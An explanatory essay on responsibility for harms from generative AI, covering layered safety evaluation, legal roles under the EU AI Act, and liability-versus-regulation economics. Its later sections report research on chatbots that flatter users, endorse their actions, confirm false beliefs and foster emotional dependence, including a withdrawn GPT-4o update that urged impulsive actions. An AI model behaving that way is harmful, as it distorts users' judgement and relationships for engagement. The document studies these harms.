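# Who should answer for the harms generative AI does to users and society

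## The three layers of harm and the parties involved

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually at a person's request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, are the most familiar kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred independent experts, reports that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning by early 2026.

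Use on that scale does harm as well as good, and the harm arises in different ways. A chatbot gives a sick person bad advice. A scammer uses software that works as designed to clone a company director's voice and order a bank transfer. Magazine editors close submissions because they receive too many machine-written stories, although no single story would have been a problem. To decide who should answer for these harms, it helps to know where each one arises and what "answer for" means.

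### Three layers

A common way of sorting these harms comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides the safety testing of AI systems into three layers, each covering more of a system's surroundings than the last.

At the capability layer, testers examine the system and its technical parts on their own: the model, its training data, and the filters on its output. The user layer ("human interaction" in the paper) covers who uses the system, what they want from it, how it affects them, and how easily they can use it to harm someone else. The societal layer ("systemic impact") covers effects on institutions, the economy, culture, and the natural environment that appear when many people use AI.

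Definitions of "systemic risk" differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines systemic risks as those that come from widespread use of AI across society. In the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and large enough to matter across the Union. A model that helped one person build a weapon could pose a systemic risk under the EU definition even if that risk did not come from widespread use.

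### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example. Tests at the capability layer measure how often the system produces falsehoods. Testers check its output against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or run a fixed set of questions such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats false answers learned from human writing. A bad score means that the system can produce falsehoods, but not that anybody will believe them. A fabricated video of a cat scuba diving fools no one, while a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead many people.

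Whether people believe misinformation is a question for the user layer, and answering it requires experiments on people. Researchers show volunteers a mixture of human-made and machine-made items and ask which is which, or measure whether opinions on a policy shift after reading. Several studies collected by Weidinger and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. Belief also depends on readers' earlier views, their trust in the source, and repetition. Labelling some items as fake is meant as a safeguard, but it may lead readers to trust unlabelled items more, an effect that testing the model alone would not reveal.

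At the societal layer, researchers ask whether people trust the news less, whether falsehoods are accumulating in shared sources such as Wikipedia, and whether wrongdoers now find it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. Population surveys can track some of this, but they take time and can only measure effects after a system has been released. Forecasts can be made earlier, but they involve a good deal of guesswork.

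An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon involved all three layers of harm in May 2023. It spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly dropped. The damage required an AI capable of making a believable photograph, but also a platform that spread it, editors who believed it and a market that reacted quickly.

### Why context decides

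The argument behind the framework comes from safety engineering. Older methods examined how each component of a system might fail and judged the whole system from those checks. This worked for plants handling dangerous materials under fixed procedures, but it works much less well for software, because people use software in ways nobody planned and an accident can come from a combination of parts that each work properly. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that a capability test is only a proxy for harm. For example, an image generator gets the same test scores whether people use it to illustrate a children's book or to fabricate evidence.

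In a later experiment, *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots questions about health and money, then had another AI model rate the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. The model rated each answer once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person. Professionals in health care or finance wrote the profiles. Identical answers scored 5 ("safe") without a profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. For people with few vulnerabilities, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly. When the researchers added details about the person's circumstances to the questions, as users might do themselves, the gap narrowed but did not close.

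The size of that drop is weak evidence, because the researchers did not validate the judge against human experts on any scale, and a model that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any advice. The direction is more convincing, since it held for all three chatbots and both subjects. It is also consistent with *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which argues that fixed tests cannot capture harms that build up over a long exchange between a person and a system.

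Weidinger and colleagues say the boundaries between the layers are gradual. Testers who attack a system to see whether it will misbehave learn about its capabilities, and if they also record how much effort the attack took, they learn something about the user layer. If a system works worse for one group of users, that may be an early sign of unequal effects across society. Influence also runs from people back to the model, because the opinions of those who rate its answers during training shape it.

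Researchers can disagree about which layer a given fault belongs to. Weidinger and colleagues place the examination of training data at the capability layer. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) put poor training data largely at the societal layer because they see it as reflecting the broader systems around the model. The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because a harm can start at one layer and affect people at another. It therefore helps to ask separately where the cause lies and who feels the effect.

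### The parties

One incident that Li and colleagues describe involves nearly all the parties. A Canadian lawyer in a divorce case cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. She said afterwards that she had not realised it could do that.

OpenAI was both the developer, which builds and trains the model, and the deployer, which puts the model into a product or service. These are often the same company, but if the lawyer had used a legal research tool that another firm had built on OpenAI's model, that firm would have been the deployer. The lawyer was the user. The judge and the opposing side were non-users, who had to deal with false precedents without having chosen to use an AI system. Li and colleagues call such people "non-interacting stakeholders", a group that also includes organisations, communities (such as visual artists) and society at large.

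Two more parties, regulators and auditors, are outside the incident. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. An auditor independently checks a system or a company against a stated standard and reports a judgement. An auditor may test the model, but may also look at how the company governs itself and what records it keeps.

European law cuts these roles differently, which matters for anyone reading about duties under the AI Act. The definitions that the European Commission publishes line up with everyday usage only roughly:

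| Party | Nearest term in the AI Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | Also covers a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name |
| Deployer | Provider, often "downstream provider" | Building another company's model into one's own AI system makes one a provider |
| User at work | Deployer | Covers anyone using a system under their own authority in professional life |
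| User at home | None | The definition of "deployer" leaves out personal, non-professional use |
| Non-user | None | "Affected persons" appears in the article without a definition |
| Regulator | Market surveillance authority; AI Office | The authority is national, while the AI Office belongs to the Commission |
| Auditor | Conformity assessment body | Tests, certifies and inspects as a third party |

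Under the Act, then, the Canadian lawyer would have been a deployer.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Saying that someone is responsible for a harm can mean at least four things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a ship's captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he had a duty. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and sets out what must be true for each meaning to apply.

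Causation is the easiest to establish. An actor is a cause of a harm if its conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Several actors can meet this test at once. In the court case, false citations reached the court only because the model invented precedents and the lawyer filed them unchecked.

To be to blame, an actor must also have been able to act otherwise, have been in a position to foresee the result, and have fallen short of the care that people owe one another. The lawyer's plea of ignorance concerns foresight, and it helps her only if a careful lawyer could not have known better. In the view of Porter and colleagues, the model cannot be to blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise, so blame must fall on people and institutions.

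Whether someone owes compensation is a legal question with its own rules. Under negligence, the most common route in English-speaking countries, the person suing must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. There are exceptions to this pattern. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and people harmed by defective products can sue under strict liability without proving carelessness.

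A duty to prevent harm can exist before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues propose that it should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the means its holder has, and free of conflict with that person's other tasks. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date is badly placed to be responsible for delaying the launch.

People often switch between these meanings. An investor who sold shares at a loss during the Pentagon scare could correctly say that the maker of the image generator helped cause her loss. To win damages from the company for negligence, she would also have to show that it owed her a duty of care, which is much harder.

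Shifting responsibility can also leave the person closest to the harm with all the blame. After an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability. She had been negligent, but investigators had also documented engineering failures, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who absorbs the blame for a whole system as a car's bonnet absorbs a crash. A user who fails to check a chatbot's answer could easily be blamed in the same way.

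### Who should test what

Weidinger and colleagues also propose who should do the testing at each layer. In their proposal, developers lead the testing at the capability layer because they know most about what they are building and have the most say over it. Companies that turn models into applications lead at the user layer because they can adjust the filters, adapt the model to a purpose, and see how customers behave. Governments, civic groups and other third parties lead at the societal layer because they know fields such as finance or public health and can draw on public data. Governments also have a standing duty to protect the public over the long run.

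Each party leads the work at its own layer but shares it with the others. The paper also calls for independent testers at the capability layer, partly because a developer who can see a test will tune the system to pass it. Where one company both builds the model and sells the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it leads at both the capability and user layers.

All the authors worked for a developer, and their scheme assigns the layer that is hardest to measure mainly to others. That makes sense for measurement, since government statisticians are better than an AI laboratory at detecting a decline in public trust. But they cannot change what a model produces, so the party best able to measure a harm may be a poor choice for preventing it. The same paper concedes that developers often control the interactions between layers.

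The division depends entirely on who is "best placed", which in the paper means having the expertise, infrastructure and established practice, but not necessarily a motive to look for harms. Weidinger and colleagues do insist that evaluation must have consequences, and they ask for well-staffed teams, separate from the people who build the system, with incentives to report accurately. But that advice is for an organisation that already wants to find harms, and a company may have nothing to gain from examining its usage data, even if the data would reveal a harm.

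Based on who was harmed in 499 publicly reported incidents, Li and colleagues argue that developers are "rarely incentivized" to do safety work at the user and societal layers, because non-users harmed by failures there have only indirect and inefficient ways to seek redress. They conclude that outside bodies will probably have to reward or enforce improvements at those layers.

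## How a harm becomes a cost to the developer, or fails to

Li and colleagues argue on economic grounds that developers have little reason to prevent these harms. A company that cares only about profit will prevent a harm if prevention costs it less than the harm would. It will ignore the harm to other people unless that harm also costs the company money, such as when a customer leaves or a court awards damages.

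### The developer's choice

Call the developer's level of care x. Care means anything that makes harm less likely or less serious: testing, filters, staff who handle reports of abuse, a later launch. It costs an amount C(x). As care rises, the expected harm H(x) falls, where expected harm is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. If we count everyone's losses together, the best level of care is the one that minimises

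C(x) + H(x).

The developer pays for all of the care but bears only part of the harm. If s is the fraction of the harm that comes back to it as a cost, it minimises

C(x) + s · H(x).

This fraction is the internalised share. It is 1 when the developer bears the whole harm and 0 when it bears none.

The idea comes from the economics of accidents. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a firm that minimises x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where x is the money the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, q the chance that the victim sues, h the harm if an accident happens, and y the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. A firm that faces a 50% chance of a suit, and could pay for only half the harm, will behave as if the harm were a quarter of its real size,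 so s is 0.25. Shavell's formula covers only lawsuits, while the broader s also includes customers, investors and fines.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the outcome depends on s, the share of the harm the developer pays for. Let x be the level of care, from 0 to 1. In millions of dollars, let care cost 50x², so that each further step costs more than the last, and let the expected harm be 100(1−x). The combined cost is lowest at x = 1, where care costs 50 million and no harm remains. But the developer minimises 50x² + 100s(1−x), so it chooses x = s. If s is 0.1, it spends half a million on care and leaves 90 million of expected harm, of which it pays 9 million. Full care would raise its total cost from 9.5 million to 50 million.

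Care can also cost revenue. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, and some users will go elsewhere. If a level of care x costs the developer 5x in revenue, its best choice drops from 0.1 to 0.05. If the loss is 15x, its best choice is 0, because even when the first bit of care is almost free to provide, it loses more in sales than the developer's share of the harm it would prevent. Counting the lost revenue as a real loss to society would lower the social optimum only to 0.95 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. If customers instead reward care with an extra 5x in revenue, the developer chooses 0.15.

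The model leaves out people who want to prevent harm for its own sake, though AI companies employ some of them. It shows what a developer would do for profit alone, which makes it useful for examining what each outside pressure adds.

### Customers and competition

Customers can punish a company by buying less from it, without help from a court or a regulator. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that, for many common products, this threat and safety regulation work well enough that lawsuits by injured customers cost more than they are worth. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla, a natural juice maker, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after E. coli in its drinks killed one person and made sixty others ill. Companies can also earn money from safety,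 as Volvo has by charging a premium for cars that do well in crash tests.

In their chainsaw example, a guard costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected injuries. Buyers who know this will pay $25 more for a saw with a guard, so the manufacturer fits one even though no law requires it. In the model, well-informed buyers subtract the expected cost of injury from the price they will pay, which pushes s towards 1 for harm to the buyer.

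Parts of the AI market fit this argument fairly well. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to work best on widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely, and on large firms, which have several product lines and a long future to protect. The leading chatbots and their makers match that description. Business customers add to the pressure. A bank can test a model before it signs a contract, pay specialists to look for faults, and refuse to renew, so a developer that disappoints it once may lose years of sales. The invented precedents in the Canadian divorce case are the kind of fault pressure from such buyers can correct. The lawyer who used the product suffered for the error, knew which product had caused it, and would presumably have paid for one that did not make up cases. Developers have good commercial reasons to work on that problem even if nobody sues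 them.

The market protects people in this way, though, only if the person harmed is the buyer or someone the buyer has to keep happy. That person must also notice the harm and connect it with the product early enough to affect the next purchase. A safer product must be available, and buyers must be able to tell that it is safer. Customers must also dislike the behaviour that harms them, and they may not dislike being flattered by a chatbot.

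Polinsky and Shavell accept much of this. They write that sales may hardly fall when losses are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, slow to appear, or hidden. They treat harm to strangers separately. When an oil spill ruins a fishing ground, the fishermen cannot punish the oil company by buying elsewhere, so the case for making firms pay damages is stronger when the victims are strangers than when they are customers. Much of the harm from generative AI falls on strangers. A scammer who clones a company director's voice has no reason to stop buying the software that made it possible, and the magazine editors who closed submissions had not bought the software that people used to flood them with stories.

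The evidence for market discipline is also narrower than the Tylenol story suggests. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with dramatic cases, and the buyers in those cases were sometimes mistaken about the danger. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a later American study blamed the drivers. A better argument is that liability produced no measurable gain in safety for the few widely sold products that researchers had studied. But Polinsky and Shavell think their conclusion applies best to products such as drugs and cars, which are also under heavy safety regulation, so it is unclear how well pressure from customers would work on its own.

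Competition gives developers more reason to provide what customers want, whatever that is. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) describes chatbots as successors to search engines and social media, whose business models often put engagement and revenue ahead of public welfare. But it considers more competition a possible remedy, citing the legal scholar Jack Balkin's argument that platforms competing for users have more reason to offer what users want, including better moderation.

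In the model, competition enlarges the revenue effect of care, whether positive or negative. If careful products sell better, a careless developer loses more revenue when it has rivals. If care annoys customers, a rival with a more permissive product could increase the revenue loss from 5x to 15x, and the developer's care would fall from 0.05 to zero. In either case, competition does not make a stranger's loss more costly to the developer.

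### Publicity, investors and staff

A company that harms people who are not its customers may lose little through its reputation. Pollution is a fair test, because most people who live near a factory don't buy from it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' market value after they broke environmental laws with the legal penalties they faced. Share prices fell by roughly as much as the penalties would explain. If investors had expected customers or staff to leave these companies, prices should have fallen further. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result on the original data. It also repeated the study on more recent data, where share prices fell by less, and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

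So investors passed on the legal penalty without adding much of their own. If AI companies are like polluters in this respect, bad press about harm to strangers will add little to s unless it comes with a fine or a court judgment. But AI companies may be different. An average can hide a few companies that suffered badly, and a developer that depends on a few sought-after researchers has more to fear from a bad name than a factory does. However, employees can also have reasons to keep quiet, like the engineer in Porter and colleagues' example whose bonus depends on a launch date.

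Publicity can also prompt a response that does nothing for the victims. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases that companies issued before and after major violations of environmental, labour or consumer safety law. Companies did more to improve their reputations after the violations were exposed, but these efforts typically did not benefit the people the companies had harmed. An AI developer criticised for voice-cloning fraud could similarly pay for computer lessons in schools, and its reputation might recover while the fraud continued.

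### The chain from harm to damages

A lawsuit can make a company pay for a harm even if its customers are content and its reputation is intact. But first somebody must notice the harm, trace it to the developer, sue, win, and collect the money. Multiplying the probabilities of these five steps gives the share of the harm that the developer pays for. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each assumes that the previous step has happened.

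| Step | A chatbot's bad advice injures a user | A user's misuse harms a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The victim traces it to the developer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The victim sues | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The victim wins | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share of the harm that the developer pays | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Internalised share from lawsuits | 0.16 | 0.03 |

None of the stranger's chances looks hopeless on its own, but when they are combined, the developer pays for only about 3% of the harm. Even if the stranger won every case and collected in full, the developer would pay for less than 10%, because most harms never reach court.

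Harms spread across society tend not to become costs to the developer. Shavell lists the reasons in his discussion of health and environmental risks. It may be impossible to tell whether a person's lung cancer came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Harm may also take many years to appear, or be so widely dispersed that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. A fall in public trust in the news could have all three features, and it would be very hard to tell how much of it each company's model had caused.

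The cost of suing discourages people with small claims. In studies that Polinsky and Shavell cite, the two sides' combined legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive. An editor who has lost a few afternoons to machine-written stories will not hire a lawyer to seek compensation for that time.

A victim who does sue may well lose. *Safeguarding human values* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2024) assesses whether seven areas of American law could hold an AI company accountable in five imagined cases. Of its 35 ratings, 26 are "unlikely" and the other nine are "maybe". It rates success as unlikely under all seven areas in a case where only rich public schools offer AI-assisted learning and other pupils fall behind. It rates three areas as "maybe" in a case where a user becomes obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner and self-harms.

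One of the main obstacles the paper identifies is causation, because it is exceptionally difficult to prove how such a complex and opaque system caused a particular injury. The paper's ratings are judgements about hypothetical cases under the law as of early 2024, and real suits may go differently. Still, the ratings suggest that the chance of winning given in the table is not obviously too low.

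### Liability or regulation

A regulator can bypass this chain by requiring a level of care before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a rule in the worked example requires x = 0.5 from a developer that would otherwise choose 0.1. Harm falls from 90 million to 50 million, and the combined cost to everyone falls from 90.5 million to 62.5 million. But the developer's own costs rise by 8 million, so it will be tempted to ignore the rule. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 16 million to make complying cheaper than ignoring the rule. If the rule binds every rival, the developer also loses less revenue by taking care, because customers can no longer switch to a laxer product.

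Regulation also has problems, and Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four factors that help decide between liability and regulation.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No official could know the danger from that particular tree, so it makes sense for the owner to decide how careful to be and pay for any damage. Officials are in a better position when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with speeding past a school, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that they have and the firm lacks.

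Liability is a weaker deterrent when the party at fault could not pay the damages. A firm that would go bankrupt after a small disaster has no financial reason to worry about a bigger one, and Shavell notes that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than its assets would cover. The chance of escaping a suit weakens liability too. Both problems favour regulation, which does not depend on anyone collecting damages afterwards.

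Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm has happened, whereas inspectors must also check firms that would never have hurt anyone. But if a harm is common, thousands of separate lawsuits may cost more than one rule.

Shavell was writing about accidents in general. Applied to generative AI, his factors point roughly as follows:

| Factor | Capability layer | User layer | Societal layer |
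|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Liability: the developer knows its own system best | Mostly liability: developers and deployers can see how people use the product, though they know less about non-users | Regulation: public bodies have the wider data, although nobody knows the risk well |
| Ability to pay | Liability for ordinary faults, regulation for possible disasters | Liability for single injuries by large companies, regulation where small companies can do great harm | Regulation: the total harm may exceed any company's assets |
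| Chance of escaping suit | Liability if the fault leaves a record, otherwise regulation | Liability for many injured users, regulation for strangers who cannot trace the harm | Regulation: the harm is dispersed and has many causes |
| Administrative cost | Liability for rare faults, regulation if one test can cover every copy of a model | Liability for rare, serious harm, regulation for frequent, small harm | Regulation, though measuring the harm is expensive |

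In the table, the case for regulation is clearest at the societal layer, but that is also where a regulator would find it hardest to say what a developer should do. A rule has to require a specific act, and nobody yet knows which change to a chatbot would restore a given amount of trust in the news. At the user layer, the case for regulation depends heavily on who gets hurt. The developer of an image generator may face a credible threat of a lawsuit from a paying customer but almost no such threat from a stranger whose face appears in a fake picture.

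Shavell's model shows how quickly the balance can tip. In his numerical example, each firm could cause harm of somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000. The regulator cannot tell the firms apart, so it sets one standard for all of them, and the best it can do is to require $86.12 of spending on care. That is too much for the less dangerous firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Shavell then compares this standard with liability alone:

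| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better of the two alone | Best standard if firms also face liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the best policy combines both methods. A modest standard makes everyone take some care, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. In the last case, the threat is too weak to add anything, even though the chance of a suit is 50%. The stranger's chance in the table of lawsuit steps is much lower, about 10% before considering whether the suit would succeed.

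The tipping point depends on the numbers chosen, especially how much the firms differ, since a single standard works well when they are alike. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a regulator could get to know each of them instead of setting one crude standard for thousands of firms it doesn't know. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that these companies are relatively visible to the law, but doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough to keep up with them.

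Shavell's basic model also assumes that firms understand the risks they create. In his extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. If the firms underestimate the danger, the threat of lawsuits leads to even less care than in the basic model, and regulation becomes more attractive. Developers may similarly underestimate slow or indirect harms that never show up in their own data.

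Liability can also make developers too cautious. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that fear of a mistaken judgment can stop firms from doing things that benefit society. A developer that expected to pay for illnesses its product did not cause might withdraw a medical chatbot that helped far more people than it hurt. In that case, clear safety standards may work better in place of liability than alongside it.

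Ball proposes such an exchange. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered for inspection and met a heightened standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In the model, this removes most of what lawsuits add to s for harm to strangers and relies on certification to keep x up. If lawsuits made developers pay for only 3% of that harm to begin with, strangers would give up little, and even a fairly modest standard could leave them safer. But certifiers might compete for business by lowering their standards. Ball includes safeguards against this, and if they failed, strangers would have neither a meaningful standard nor a right to sue the developer.

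## Harm to people who use the system

The buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's example would pay extra for a chainsaw guard because they want to avoid injury. But a chatbot can harm its users in ways they enjoy at the time, and customers who prefer the harmful version of a product reward the company for supplying it.

The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its users, flatters them and endorses their actions, whether or not they deserve it. Emotional attachment to a chatbot and over-reliance on its advice raise the same problem. In the model of the developer's choice, curbing any of these counts as care, and it may reduce revenue. Harm that users enjoy is also hard to sue over, because people are less likely to notice it. In the invented figures for a chatbot's bad advice, cutting the chance that somebody notices the harm from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the internalised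 share from 0.16 to about 0.02, which is below the share for harm to a stranger.

### How approval shapes a model

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to continue text. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. People cannot read millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would like. If the people who supplied the ratings liked agreement a little more than correction, the preference model scores agreement a little higher, and the chatbot learns to agree with users even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter them.

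Tests of the finished product can have the same effect. In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. If the new version gets higher ratings and more use, it looks like an improvement. But the developer cannot tell from these figures whether a user came back because the chatbot solved her problem or because it told her she was right about her sister.

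Both steps went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Its results on OpenAI's standard tests were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

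OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company had access to the training records and was admitting a mistake. But it called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it could not say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed because it had made several changes at once.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, for example by ruling on a moral question that the user should settle. Claude produced 32 answers to each prompt. The answers that a standard preference model scored highest took over the user's judgement about as often as the answers in general did. So a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness does not necessarily favour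 such answers, though this one did little to discourage them.

### Flattery and judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models flatter their users. Across eleven leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

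The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight rounds of chat, people with the endorsing version felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

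Random assignment means that the chatbot's behaviour caused these differences, but we can't tell how much came from flattery and how much from criticism, because the comparison version told people they had behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a neutral version that gave several perspectives without taking sides. For three weeks, most of the study's 1,364 American participants discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no such conversations. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

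That is a small difference, and the flattering version did not reduce the time people spent with others, their intellectual humility or their emotional well-being. The researchers had also chosen topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller still. But three weeks is a short time, and a slight effect on each person adds up when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

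In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was the choice of 54.6% of them, so a developer that ran this as a product test would release that version. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

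Sharma and colleagues found similar evidence in real use. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe, such as when the chatbot confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

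The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending an ex-partner a message it had drafted. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage the mistakes users regretted and reinforce the ones they had not noticed.

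On its own, this is only a correlation. People who seek validation may also give a thumbs-up more readily, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The experiments by Cheng and by Ibrahim partly fill that gap, because they varied the chatbot's behaviour at random and people still preferred the flattering version.

### Attachment and dependence

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how such a chatbot's uncritical, affirming replies encourage people to confide in it, which deepens their reliance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly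 through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to tell which comes first. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

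Although the trial was randomised, it does not show that chatbots make people lonely. Participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

In the randomised part, engaging design did better than one might expect. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though the advantage faded with heavy use. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that among people who were already highly dependent, dependence fell more with the engaging voice than with text. But the engaging voice also kept people talking for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and a comparison that holds time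 constant would miss any harm done that way.

Kirk and colleagues tested warmth more directly. They altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that claimed feelings and sought a relationship. Then 2,028 adults each talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade, however, and people with the warm versions felt sadder at the end of conversations and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was neither better nor worse than that of people with the cold versions.

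Kirk and colleagues compare this split between liking and wanting to the early stages of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11. The statistical evidence for the first figure is modest, and wanting to chat is far from addiction. But the pattern matters for product tests, because a short trial will overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month, and return visits may stay high after the enjoyment has faded.

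People's attachment to the chatbot peaked at a moderate level of warmth and dropped at the highest, where they seem to have found it off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the peak. A similar reaction may explain why OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Moderate flattery may keep customers coming back to a chatbot that they would reject if it gushed.

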